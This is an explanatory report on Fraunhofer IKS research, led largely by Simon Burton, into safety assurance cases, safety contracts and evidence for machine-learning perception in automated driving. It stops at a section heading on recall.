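# Fraunhofer IKS research on safety assurance cases for machine learning in automated driving

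## The institute, assurance cases and the gap between intended and specified behaviour

The Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) in Munich is part of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's large organisation for applied research. Its staff study how to build software and AI for uses in which an error can injure someone, such as automated driving. A self-driving car finds pedestrians, vehicles and signs in camera images using machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. Nobody can fully specify what this function should do on a public road. Researchers at IKS ask how a manufacturer can still argue, with evidence, that the function is acceptably safe. Engineers call this kind of argument an assurance case, or in many documents a "safety case".

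Fraunhofer IKS, directed by Mario Trapp, offers companies structured assurance cases for AI-based driving functions. Much of the research behind them comes from Simon Burton. He received his doctorate from the University of York in 2001 for work on verifying safety-critical software, then spent about twenty years in the car industry, ending as Director of Vehicle Systems Safety at Robert Bosch GmbH. In September 2020 he joined Fraunhofer IKS's leadership as Scientific Director Safety Assurance. He still held that position in about August 2023, according to the institute's *Portrait of Simon Burton*. By 4 July 2024, according to the University of York's *Spotlight profile* of that date, he was York's Chair of Systems Safety and business lead of its Centre for Assuring Autonomy. He also led the development of ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles.

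The founding paper of this work predates Burton's time at IKS. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) set out the problem that the later research tries to solve. It went online in 2019 and appeared in a 2020 volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Burton signed it as an employee of Robert Bosch GmbH. Four of his co-authors worked at York and the fifth, Tom Lawton, at Bradford Royal Infirmary. Other projects were joint from the start. IKS's sister institute, Fraunhofer IESE, announced one of these, LOPAAS, in the 2021 press release *Autonome Systeme erfordern Paradigmenwechsel im Safety Engineering*. In LOPAAS, the two institutes and York develop a method for assuring autonomous vehicles.

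### Assurance cases and how engineers draw them

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It depends on assumptions about where and how the system will operate. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) warn that an argument that is convincing before release may not stay valid as those circumstances change. For a driving function, the case has to cover every condition that meets the assumptions and justify the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the engineers have applied all their countermeasures.

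A long argument in prose is hard to check, so many safety engineers draw it. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that came out of York in the 1990s, has a separate shape for each kind of statement: claims, strategies for breaking a claim into smaller ones, evidence, context and assumptions. A minimal diagram for a pedestrian detector needs three boxes:

- a claim: "The detector reports pedestrians in the car's path early enough for the car to stop";
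- a context box beside it: "City streets in daylight and dry weather, at up to 50 km/h";
- an evidence box beneath it: "Results of a test on 100,000 labelled images recorded on such streets".

The context box states the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. An arrow runs from the claim to the evidence, and much of a reviewer's job is to check whether the evidence supports the claim. For example, a reviewer might ask whether the recordings included children, wheelchairs and people half hidden by parked vans, and how many misses are tolerable. In a real case, engineers would put a strategy and several narrower claims between the top claim and the test, each claim with its own evidence. The diagram makes unsupported claims easy to spot, but reviewers still have to judge whether the support is good enough.

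### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

Car makers had a safety standard, ISO 26262, well before they began to use machine learning for driving. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. In *Safety assurance under uncertainty*, a set of slides from his time at IKS, Burton (2022) divides these malfunctions into random hardware errors and systematic errors in hardware or software. Examples include a broken camera cable and a programming bug. Engineers model how such a fault spreads through the vehicle, then eliminate it or contain its effects.

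A pedestrian detector can fail even when all its components are in working order. ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that come from insufficiencies of the function itself and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Specification insufficiencies are missing, wrong or incomplete statements of safe behaviour or of the conditions the car will meet. Performance insufficiencies are limits of the trained model, such as poor generalisation to unfamiliar images. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the input that exposes an insufficiency and can lead to a hazard, as low sun behind a pedestrian could.

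Engineers who follow ISO 21448 search for triggering conditions and respond to each one they find by changing the design or restricting the ODD. They then argue that the conditions they have not found are rare enough. Burton and McDermid identify a gap in that last step, since the standard gives no guidance on how to set a numerical criterion for "rare enough". When Burton and colleagues wrote in 2019, work on the standard also concentrated on driver assistance, where a human still drives the car.

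### The semantic gap

The difficulty begins with the safety requirements, before any model is trained. In *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Bergenhem, Johansson and colleagues observed that an automated vehicle's tasks are partly implicit, which makes it harder to argue that its safety requirements are complete and correct. They called this a growing semantic gap and proposed refining the requirements in more steps and amending ISO 26262 accordingly.

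Burton and colleagues define the semantic gap, following earlier work, as the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its written specification says. The gap arises when the intentions are more varied than the specification. One of their examples is a solid line in the middle of the road. Drivers cross it to get around an obstacle, and other drivers expect them to. A car that strictly obeyed the rule against crossing could cause a rear-end collision. A specification that permits crossing has to state when, and the list of conditions has no obvious end.

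Burton and colleagues are less hopeful than Bergenhem and colleagues that further refinement can close the gap between intended and specified behaviour, because they trace it to causes that refinement doesn't remove. The most obvious cause is the environment. City traffic contains people and vehicles of many shapes, speeds and abilities. It also changes over time, as new forms of transport appear, and people will adapt their behaviour to automated cars. Burton and colleagues call this an open context and consider a complete specification of it very difficult, if not impossible.

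The system's own complexity widens the gap. An automated car combines cameras, radar and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) because each has weaknesses. It merges their readings into a model of the surroundings, predicts what other road users will do and selects a manoeuvre. Each stage has technical limits that affect how the car can react.

The remaining cause is that decisions move from people to the machine. In the SAE classification, a Level 3 car can prompt its driver to take over, while a Level 4 car must operate without that fallback within its ODD. The specification of a Level 4 car must therefore state what to do in every situation, including those in which the car cannot reach a completely safe state. Human drivers used their own judgement in such cases, so nobody had to specify the behaviour in writing.

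Engineers who cannot define a pedestrian in rules can instead train a neural network on many pictures of pedestrians, but the network may still behave in ways they did not intend. Burton and colleagues give a hypothetical example. In one video frame, the network assigns a probability of 83% that part of the image contains a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it assigns the same object 26% for a human being and 67% for a road sign. The figures are not evidence of how often this happens. A single bad frame need not be dangerous, since software that tracks objects over time can compensate for it, but a long run of bad frames could be.

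From this they derive a paradox, a "no free lunch" effect: learning from data shifts the problem without removing it. The engineer no longer has to specify the intended behaviour but must still show that the learned behaviour matches it, without the specification that nobody could write. Burton's slides call this "data as the specification" and note that the data include no explicit definition of safe behaviour. Each label gives the right answer for one image but not for the images that fall between the labelled ones. Inspecting the network does not show whether it behaves as intended, because people cannot easily interpret what it has learned, and its confidence scores may not match the probability that it is right. Testing helps only as far as the test images represent the road, which again depends on whether anyone has described the road completely.

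### Remedies and their price

Burton and colleagues review what developers were already doing about each cause of the gap. Developers simplify the environment by restricting where and how the vehicle operates, so it does less than they originally intended. Level 3 functions run only on certain stretches of motorway, in limited weather and without overtaking. Level 4 services stay inside city districts for which the developer has detailed maps and validation data.

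Developers keep the system manageable by confining machine learning to well-defined functions with limited influence on safety. They back it up with parallel sensors, plausibility checks and infrastructure, such as traffic lights that transmit their status. Because less then depends on the learned component, it is easier to validate. However, the car needs many more components and costs more overall.

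Developers also limit the decisions they delegate. They require a driver to supervise a Level 3 function, put a safety driver in Level 4 test cars, or have the vehicle stop at the roadside when a situation is ambiguous and possibly critical. This also restricts the function, since a supervised car does not free its occupant and frequent stops make a car less useful as transport. It is also the least dependable of these measures. *Mind the Gaps*, whose second case study covers an advisory system for treating sepsis in intensive care, warns that busy doctors may come to accept the system's recommendations without question, even though they make the final decision. Something similar happened on the road in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Burton notes in his slides on the accident that the system failed to detect the pedestrian correctly and that the safety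 driver failed to notice that it was not working properly.

Since none of these measures closes the gap at design time, Burton and colleagues expect engineers to keep amending the specification and the assurance case while the cars are in operation, as they learn how the cars behave and how attitudes to acceptable safety differ between countries. The maker can then relax the early restrictions step by step. The drawback is that the first vehicles have the tightest limits, and the maker has to support each extension with evidence. In 2019 Burton and colleagues saw no consensus on how to structure a compelling case for highly automated driving.

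An incomplete specification also has moral and legal consequences. Burton and colleagues describe a responsibility gap: people deserve blame for an outcome only if they had relevant control over it and knowledge of it, and a manufacturer that cannot fully specify or foresee a car's behaviour may lack both. To narrow this gap, they propose reflective equilibrium, a method they take chiefly from the philosopher John Rawls. A mixed team judges boundary scenarios, such as exceeding the speed limit to avoid an obstacle, compares these judgements with its principles and with what is technically feasible, and revises either side until they fit. The method covers only design and leaves open who is to blame for events that originate later. Burton and colleagues also describe a liability gap, which concerns compensation and which they examine under English law. An employer is vicariously liable for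 an employee's negligent driving, but a machine is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort (a civil wrong), so the victim loses that claim when a machine replaces the employee. Claims against the manufacturer only partly replace it, for instance because the manufacturer has a defence if the defect arose after the product left its hands. Burton and colleagues therefore suggest a statutory vicarious liability, which would treat the system as a person solely to make its user liable. Automated cars are already a special case in the UK, where the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer liable.

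### Complexity, management and regulation

At IKS, Burton took up the problem again with John McDermid of York, and they published *Closing the gaps* in January 2023. IKS hosts the report and York holds the copyright. The report builds on a study of complex systems that Burton and colleagues at York had carried out for the Royal Academy of Engineering. In *Automated driving and safety*, Burton (2021) had already concluded from that study that it was unrealistic to expect a manufacturer to establish, before release, a level of safety that would remain adequate for the vehicle's lifetime.

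Burton and McDermid explain how the semantic gap leads to doubt about the assurance case itself. Specification uncertainty concerns what counts as safe behaviour and which conditions the car will meet. Technical uncertainty concerns how the components will perform, for example on an input unlike any they have processed before. Assurance uncertainty is not knowing whether the argument is complete and valid. Specification uncertainty adds to assurance uncertainty. If the description of the ODD is incomplete, nobody can tell whether the test data are complete, so a good test result supports the claim less than it seems to.

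They also look for causes of failure outside the vehicle, in management and operations and in regulation and governance. For the Tempe accident, Burton's slides list failures of the system and the driver, as well as inadequate engineering and operating processes, a lack of oversight of the safety driver, and a failure to regulate accountability for automated driving. An assurance case for the pedestrian detector alone would have covered only some of these causes.

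Burton and McDermid want an assessment of how hard a new function's task is to model completely before a regulator allows the function on the road. A function that reads traffic signs and warns of the speed limit leaves less uncertainty than one that recognises pedestrians for an automated car in a city. Where existing standards do not fit the function, Burton and McDermid give the regulator three options: restrict the function until the standards fit, accept an argument that other measures achieve equivalent safety, or prohibit the system.

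Numerical targets help little at this stage. Burton and McDermid cite a figure from EU regulation of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, or one in ten million hours. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet meets this target, an operator would need about 30 million hours of driving without such an event. That would take 1,000 cars nearly three and a half years of driving day and night, with no relevant change to the software or the streets. Burton and McDermid therefore turn to a framework from the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, in which a separate regulator compares the accident rate of vehicles in use with the target. If one manufacturer's cars exceed it, the regulator might work with that company to improve them and reduce the uncertainty in their assurance. If all makes do equally badly, the fault probably lies in the common specification, and the regulator would seek to revise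 the rules.

Manufacturers and operators would track their own indicators, such as new kinds of events on the road, how often humans intervene and how many inputs differ from the training data. A worrying trend could lead to more tests, a technical change or a smaller ODD. This is all a proposal, and Burton and McDermid knew of no public data on such monitoring and feedback in the car industry. They concede that indicators that warn of accidents before they happen still need research.

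Burton and McDermid also don't expect supervisory software inside the car to avoid the gap between intended and specified behaviour. If engineers could define the conditions under which it should step in, they could have built the main system to handle those conditions. A supervisor that works from a different model of the world may still catch some errors, but Burton and McDermid doubt that it can escape "the trap of the semantic gap" in complex systems with high uncertainty.

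Field data can support or weaken an assurance case only if the limits within which each claim holds are stated. A learned component such as the pedestrian detector therefore needs a requirement precise enough to test. Burton and his co-authors write such requirements as safety contracts, under which the output must meet specified guarantees whenever the input satisfies specified assumptions.

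## The theoretical work: a safety contract, kinds of evidence and the structure of the argument

### The safety contract

Burton developed the safety contract while he was at Bosch. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann proposed it in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (2017) as a way to specify a learned component, with assumptions about both the inputs and the rest of the car.

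Two years later a team from Bosch and York turned this into a formula. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, began with the ideal case, in which the model's output equals the specified output for every possible input. Because of the semantic gap, nobody can write that specification for a pedestrian detector. They therefore replaced it with a weaker condition, which later papers write as:

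for every input i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here I is the set of all possible inputs, such as camera images. A(i) is true if image i meets the assumptions, M(i) is the model's output for that image, and G(i, M(i)) is true if the output meets the guarantees. The arrow means "implies". Engineers only have to define the limits within which an output is acceptable, not the one right output for each image. A single image that meets A but whose output violates G disproves the formula, so testers can search for such images.

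"Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to serve as G. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, written at IKS, lists what is missing: what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the detector must find one, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. The last of these depends on speed. At 50 km/h a car covers almost 14 metres per second, so with a camera that takes 20 images per second, five consecutive misses cost about 3.5 metres. A refined contract might read:

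- Assumptions: the camera works within its specification, and the car is on a city street in daylight at no more than 50 km/h.
- Guarantee: the detector finds each pedestrian within the critical range, up to C% hidden, within any sequence of N images and places the person accurately enough for the car to avoid a collision.

This work typically uses letters in place of specific values. The 2019 case study also has placeholders for the pedestrian's size in pixels, the share of the body that is hidden, the rates of false alarms and misses per image, and the permitted error in position. A manufacturer still has to choose and justify the values. If they are badly chosen, the car can be dangerous even when the contract is met.

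### Why a measured failure rate can mislead

No realistic detector will meet its contract for every image. Burton therefore gives a probabilistic version, in which P(i) is the probability that the car encounters input i in its ODD:

(sum of P(i) over inputs that meet both A and G) ÷ (sum of P(i) over inputs that meet A) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest probability of meeting the guarantees that counts as acceptably safe. The left-hand side gives common situations more weight than rare ones, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a real road because nobody knows the exact P(i). Engineers instead measure a failure rate λ, the fraction of test inputs meeting A that violate G, and check whether 1 − λ reaches AC. The failure rate counts each of these inputs equally, however often it would occur on the road.

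In a hypothetical example, a team tests a detector on 10,000 images and sets AC at 99%, so it tolerates a failure rate of up to 1%.

| Light | Test images | Failures | Failure rate | Share of real driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 70% |
| Dusk | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 30% |

The detector passes the test with 59 failures, a rate of 0.59%. On the road the rate is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.57%, so the detector fails the criterion even if the team counted every test failure correctly. At these failure rates, it meets the criterion only if dusk makes up less than about 18% of driving.

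Real detectors also vary widely with conditions. The IKS paper *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides a detector's results on BDD100K, a public set of driving images, by weather and time of day. The detector found about 65% of the labelled people overall, but an estimated 25% in fog at dawn or dusk, based on only 22 people. Weighting each situation by its frequency did not change the overall figure, because the frequencies came from the same images. The correction in the invented example requires separate knowledge of how often the car will drive at dusk.

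### From cause to failure

To trace a failure to its source, Burton adapted a model that Algirdas Avizienis and colleagues published in 2004 for computer systems in general. In his version, the cause might be that the training images contain few wheelchair users. The resulting insufficiency is that the machine-learning model generalises poorly to them. This has no effect until a wheelchair user crosses the road, which is the triggering condition. The model then makes an error and misses the person. If the software that checks the model's output does not compensate for the error, the whole machine-learning system fails and the car may act unsafely.

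Burton separates the model's error from the system's failure because engineers can intervene between them. They can also intervene earlier, for example by adding images of wheelchair users. The chain covers performance insufficiencies in the trained model. Burton leaves software bugs and hardware faults to the established standards, and in this paper he does not work out how to show that the safety requirements are complete.

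### Four kinds of evidence

Burton sorts the evidence for an assurance case into measured failure rates, tests of specific insufficiencies, design-time measures and operation-time measures. He argues that no single kind will normally be enough.

The measured failure rate is the most direct evidence of whether the system meets the acceptance criterion. However, engineers can test only a small part of all possible inputs, and failures cluster in conditions that the test set may barely contain. To demonstrate a lower failure rate, they need a more precise estimate. They also can't tell from a pass rate why the failures occurred.

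Engineers look for such reasons by testing for specific insufficiencies. They can examine whether errors come singly or in runs, how much sensor noise changes an output, or whether objects detected with a confidence of 0.8 are real about 80% of the time. In their 2019 case study, Burton and colleagues trained a small neural network on labelled street images and searched it for feature maps (grids of intermediate values) that responded to the lower half of a pedestrian. On 383 images from Munich, ten such maps were active for the lower body in 80 to 85% of cases. After the researchers masked that half of each detected person, the figure fell to between 5% and 25%.

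Counting missed pedestrians would not have revealed this dependence on visible legs. But the experiment does not show how often the dependence leads to a miss, and the network still detected the masked woman in the paper's sample picture. Such evidence supports a safety claim only if the property engineers measure is linked to dangerous failures.

Design-time measures include better criteria for choosing training data, a different learning technique, changes to the network and a narrower ODD. A record of these measures shows what the developers did, but they have to repeat the failure-rate and insufficiency tests to find out whether the measures worked.

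Operation-time measures catch errors while the car is driving. The car can compare the camera's result with radar, reject a pedestrian who seems to move impossibly fast, or slow down in bad weather. Engineers rate a measure by its diagnostic coverage, the proportion of a given class of errors that it catches. They can infer little about safety from that proportion unless they also know how many such errors the model makes. Missed pedestrians are harder to catch than false alarms, because there is no detection to check. Burton therefore suggests that developers may prefer a model with fewer misses and some extra isolated false alarms, which later software can filter out.

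Burton combines the evidence in one condition. For each relevant property, the test result must reach its validation target (the threshold set for that test) and the operation-time measures must reach the required diagnostic coverage. Engineers infer from this that 1 − λ reaches AC. Burton marks this inference with an implication arrow labelled "ind", for inductive, and calls it a "leap of faith" that the evidence should make as small as possible. Rushby (2017), a computer scientist at SRI, explains that in an inductive argument the evidence strongly suggests that the top claim is true but does not entail it. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the chosen tests and targets justify the conclusion.

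### The argument from G1 to G6

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, both then at IKS, arranged these ideas as an assurance case in GSN. The top claim, G1, is that the function fulfils its safety contract. Context boxes state the guarantees, for example that the function locates dangerous objects to within 20 cm, and how often it may fail to do so. Assumption boxes describe the environment and the rest of the system. The strategy is to show that the developers have identified the insufficiencies and their causes and have dealt with them. Five claims support G1:

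- G2: the safety requirements are complete and consistent, and they are sufficient to keep the remaining risk acceptably low.
- G3: the data are sufficient to train the model and to verify its performance.
- G4: the chosen technology and design can meet the requirements.
- G5: the trained model does meet them.
- G6: the operator and the car's technical safeguards deal adequately with insufficiencies that emerge in use.

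G2 addresses specification insufficiencies. Its first subclaim is that the developers have defined the range of inputs well enough. They can support it with a standard vocabulary for road scenes, a list of known triggering conditions and observations from real roads. The second is that meeting the detailed requirements is enough to meet the safety requirement above them. One detailed requirement might be that the output stays correct when noise changes every pixel by up to a set amount. It is easy to test such a requirement but much harder to show that all the requirements together cover everything that matters. The third subclaim is that the developers know the model's limits well enough for other parts of the car to compensate.

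Much of G3 depends on the first part of G2. Data coverage, the share of the defined operating conditions that a dataset contains, is only as meaningful as the definition. If the definition omits wheelchairs, a dataset without any could still reach 100% coverage. Because the data serve as an implicit specification, Burton and Herd also count defects in them as specification insufficiencies. They ask for evidence that the images cover the defined conditions and known triggering conditions, that they come from places comparable to the area of use, and that the training and verification sets are independent. In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, seminar slides on the same work, Burton (2023) asks what follows if developers draw both sets from the same distribution. Even sets recorded separately can omit the same conditions if they come from the same city.

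The safety case needs a separate argument that the labels are sound. People who label images by hand make mistakes, which may affect some groups more than others. If they often overlook children, the model learns from the wrong labels, and a test with the same flaw counts a missed child as correct. Synthetic images reduce this problem because the program that draws a pedestrian can also generate the label. But developers then have to show that the artificial scenes look enough like real ones and contain conditions in realistic proportions. Otherwise they may overlook triggering conditions that exist only on real roads. Public datasets benefit from wide scrutiny, but Burton and Herd still require evidence that the labels are sound and that the images represent the intended roads.

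G4 and G5 concern performance insufficiencies. For G4, developers have to show that their type of model suits the task and that it still works after they have shrunk it to fit the car's computer. For G5, they combine ordinary tests with tests of individual properties. Mathematical verification can prove that small changes to a particular image will not alter the output, but so far only for a small part of the input space or a simplified version of it. G6 covers detecting new problems by technical means and the operator's response, such as restricting the function or updating the model. An update must not improve one property while making another unacceptably worse.

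### Weak points and levels of uncertainty

A complete diagram can still contain a weak argument. For a learned component, assurance uncertainty includes not knowing how far the estimated failure rate is from the actual rate on the road. Burton and Herd look for weak points using a method that Richard Hawkins and colleagues published in 2011. Reviewers examine three kinds of assertion in the diagram, each of which can fail separately: that the stated context is right, that the evidence is trustworthy and sufficient, and that the subclaims justify the claim above them.

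Burton and Herd then grade the uncertainty with a scale from the economist Sheila Dow. Applied to the invented dusk test, the levels work roughly as follows:

- Level 1 is randomness in the world itself, such as chance variation between one set of dusk images and the next.
- Level 2 is the statistical confidence in a probability. With 50 failures in 1,000 images, the true rate for such images probably lies between about 4% and 6%.
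- Level 3 is the completeness of the evidence. The 1,000 images may contain no wet roads.
- Level 4 is knowledge of how the situation is structured. Dusk may be the wrong category, and the failures may come from something nobody thought to record.

More images of the same kind narrow the interval at level 2 but do not help at level 4, where only qualitative judgement is possible. Within each level, a second scale runs from certainty through mild and severe uncertainty to ignorance. Burton and Herd define a high-confidence argument as one whose assertions have only mild uncertainty at all four levels.

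Their pedestrian detector does not meet that definition. The developers can describe a pedestrian only in words, which leaves severe uncertainty at level 4 and possibly ignorance of characteristics that matter. Burton and Herd suggest requiring the function to detect every obstacle, restricting the environment, and gathering observations in use. The first remedy avoids the need to define a pedestrian but loses information about which obstacles may step into the road. It is also a matter of judgement where the weakness belongs in the argument. The paper's analysis lists it under evidence, whereas Burton uses it in his slides as an example of doubtful context.

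Burton and Herd's other example is out-of-distribution detection, software that raises an alarm when an input differs from the training data. All three kinds of assertion are doubtful here. The context is doubtful because developers who cannot fully define normal inputs cannot define abnormal ones either. A test may measure precisely how many of a chosen set of strange images the software catches, but the evidence is still weak at levels 3 and 4, because such images are rare in practice and nobody can show that the chosen ones resemble those the car will meet. The inference is also weak, because it may be unclear how many of the model's failures come from unfamiliar inputs. Burton and Herd propose dedicated tests, some with synthetic images, and experiments to establish whether unfamiliar inputs cause errors and how often they occur.

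### Whether a convincing case is possible

Burton and Herd argue that whether a convincing safety case is possible depends on how uncertain the environment, task and system are. If the environment and task are highly uncertain but engineers understand the system well, continued work on the argument may eventually produce enough confidence. A convincing case may also be possible for an opaque neural network with a simple, well-defined task. If all three are highly uncertain, Burton and Herd consider a convincing case "not conceivable based on current methods and technologies". A deep network that detects pedestrians in unrestricted city traffic seems to belong in that last group. Developers would have to acknowledge the remaining uncertainty, restrict the conditions of use and keep revising the argument as they learn more.

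Restricting the permitted conditions works well when the car can detect whether it is within them. In the invented example, a ban on driving at dusk would cut the failure rate to 0.1%, and a clock and a light sensor could enforce it. But A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)) is also true whenever A(i) is false, so the contract requires nothing of a car that has left its permitted conditions. *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024), a joint paper from IKS and York, fills this gap with a "resilience" claim that the system still meets its requirements when the assumptions fail, for instance because it detects this and switches the function off. Detecting conditions that nobody foresaw is the same out-of-distribution problem for which Burton and Herd found it so hard to provide evidence.

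Continued revision is better justified, since some weaknesses will appear only in use. Herd and colleagues offer one method, which keeps a separate contract for each combination of conditions and updates its estimate as results arrive, making it clear which situations are poorly tested. But ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 combinations, and many would have hardly any data. The method also gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so it can be overconfident after performance has changed. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the combined estimate does not account for situations that nobody has encountered or conceived. The first cars to meet such a situation will therefore be relying on an argument that has not yet been corrected for it.

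The answer is also hard to apply before development starts. Burton and Herd have no measure of how complex a task or an environment is, and they list a better definition as a subject for future research. *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* proposes treating the complexity of the task, the data and the model as continuous scales instead of a simple yes or no, but someone must still decide where a function falls on them. In his slides, Burton answers the question of whether machine learning will ever be safe enough with "Yes, but for which levels of complexity". His examples include linear regression for "virtual sensors", which calculate a quantity instead of measuring it, and deep networks for predicting pedestrians. Without an agreed measure, a manufacturer and a regulator could accept the framework and still disagree about whether a city district is simple enough.

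## Case studies and experiments, from chassis control to traffic signs

### Recognising a dry road by its sound

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2021) presents one of the fullest assurance cases from IKS. Four people from IKS and three from Porsche built it for a simple function, which detects from tyre noise whether a road is dry. Microphones in the wheel housings record the noise, and a classifier labels the road "dry" or "not dry". The chassis control software uses the label to estimate the tyres' grip and adjusts, for instance, the suspension or the spoiler.

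In an earlier version, the chassis software limited the label's influence so tightly that a wrong label could do little harm, and ordinary quality management was enough. The team then examined what it would take to relax those limits and gain more from the function. The classifier now had to meet a safety requirement that it must not report a dry road when the road is not dry. This requirement is rated ASIL B, the second lowest of the four safety integrity levels in ISO 26262. The opposite error, mistaking a dry road for a wet one, only makes the car more cautious than necessary, so the system can report "not dry" whenever its evidence is ambiguous.

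The engineers began by listing what could make a wet road sound dry. They considered the tyres, the road surface and the medium through which the sound travels, and broke each down into properties, such as the tyres' rubber mixture, pressure and size. Even for this function there were too many combinations to test, so experts dropped those they considered irrelevant and, for tyre size, kept only the smallest and the largest. The completeness of the tests therefore depends on their judgement. As a check, the team drove on test tracks and public roads and revised the list whenever they found an anomaly it did not account for.

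For the classifier, the developers chose adaptive generalised learning vector quantisation, a method that compares each new sound with a stored typical example, or prototype. It works as follows:

1. In training, the software extracts features from the recordings and forms one prototype for dry roads and one for other roads, as far apart as possible.
2. The developers set a distance threshold around the dry prototype.
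3. While the car is driving, a formula shifts the dry prototype to suit the current situation.
4. The software measures the distance from the new sound to the shifted prototype. If the distance is within the threshold, the road counts as dry.

In an invented example with two features, a sound at (0.5, 0.4) and a dry prototype at (0.2, 0.0) are √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 apart. The road counts as dry if the threshold is 0.6 but not if it is 0.4.

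This method made the argument easier in two ways. A prototype has the same form as the processed audio signal, so engineers who knew the acoustic properties of a dry road could check whether it was plausible. The distance also changes gradually as the sound changes, whereas a neural network may turn a small change in the input into a drastically different output. A small change near the threshold can still flip the label, but the engineers know where the threshold is. Burton and colleagues used this robustness to argue that the classifier would not behave erratically between the tread depths they had tested, which let them run considerably fewer field tests.

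In the GSN diagram, these strengths support the claim that the chosen technique suits the task. A parallel branch covers the technique's known weaknesses and the countermeasures. A single dry prototype generalises poorly, for example to a new type of road surface. The formula also sometimes moves the dry prototype slightly towards the sound of a wet road, which makes the dangerous error more likely. The distance is only a rough measure of how uncertain a classification is. The team therefore proposed adding uncertainty estimates and a detector for unfamiliar sounds.

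Burton and colleagues call the resulting case convincing, but they publish neither error rates nor the size of the test set, so readers can assess the structure of the argument but not whether the classifier is good enough for ASIL B. They recommend an evaluation by a qualified third party, and leave open what statistical performance a manufacturer should have to demonstrate and when it may stop testing.

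They also doubt that the approach would carry over easily to deep neural networks, whose complex, opaque calculations make qualitative arguments about robustness and generalisation harder. A pedestrian detector has no harmless default, because a car that braked for every doubtful shape could cause rear-end collisions.

### Pedestrian detection in KI-Absicherung

Pedestrian detection was the main use case of KI-Absicherung ("AI assurance"), a publicly funded project of the German car industry that ran from July 2019 to June 2022. The German science news service idw lists a budget of €41 million and 24 partners, while Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance* page lists 28 partners. Volkswagen led the consortium, and another Fraunhofer institute, IAIS, coordinated the science. In the subproject on assurance strategy, IKS led the planning of how to evaluate the safety requirements and the argument for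 them. Other subprojects developed the detection algorithms, the synthetic images, and the methods for testing and improving the networks.

A book chapter from the project has a similar mix of authors. Burton, Hellert and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions*, wrote it from five organisations: IKS, Continental, Volkswagen, Fraunhofer IAIS and Bosch. Burton was the only author from IKS. The chapter contains a safety contract with numbers where earlier ones had letters:

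- Assumptions: the car is in a city, and the pedestrians who matter measure between 50 and 250 cm and are 3 to 50 m away.
- Guarantees: in each frame, the detector finds every such pedestrian who is less than 50% hidden, places the box around the person to within 20 cm, and reports a confidence of at least 70%.

The numbers are illustrative, and the chapter warns that the contract may be incomplete. The choice of 50 cm still matters. If "size" means height, a person lying in the road could fall below that threshold, and the contract would not require the detector to detect them.

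Burton, Hellert and colleagues pair the contract with an example acceptance criterion. The detector must be both confident and correct for 95% of inputs, and the remaining errors must be spread equally across all scenarios. The second condition would rule out the hypothetical detector that failed mostly at dusk, but developers can only check it for scenarios they have thought to distinguish.

IKS researchers examined the precision of bounding boxes separately. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) linked the error in a box's position to the safety goal and added a conservative correction step after the detector. They wrote an assurance case for the correction and translated it into statements to be proved formally. Such a proof can support a claim about imprecise boxes, but it does not cover pedestrians for whom the detector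 produces no box.

The chapter also describes how safety engineers and machine-learning experts should produce evidence together in "evidence workstreams". A method developer builds a measure against a known weakness, such as sensitivity to rain. A test engineer designs a test of whether the measure works, and a data engineer checks that there are enough suitable images for a statistically meaningful result. A safety engineer then decides whether the result is valid evidence for the assurance case. If the measure fails the test, the team combines it with others or tries a new one. One weakness of this process is that the method developer runs the test of their own measure, so the reliability of the evidence depends heavily on how closely the safety engineer checks the test.

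The chapter's most concrete finding comes from a visual analysis tool that builds on work at IAIS. The tool lists each image and each pedestrian in a table, with properties such as brightness, the person's size in pixels and the quality of the detection. The measure of quality is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover. If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the intersection over union is 80/120, or about 0.67.

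An analyst plotted this score against the height of the pedestrians. Taller pedestrians generally scored better, as expected, but some scored poorly. The analyst selected these points, opened the images and found that some showed people on bicycles. This suggested that the network might detect cyclists poorly.

Burton, Hellert and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to investigate further and give no detection rate for cyclists. The labels could also be responsible, for instance if they treat the bicycle differently than the network does. In *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, slides from the project partner Continental, Schwalbe (2023) lists a suitable metric, statistical significance and representative test data among the requirements for a performance claim. A handful of images selected from a plot does not meet these requirements, but the developers can use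 them to decide which images to collect next. They also raise the question of whether a cyclist counts as a pedestrian, which the contract leaves open.

### How far to trust a recall of 98%

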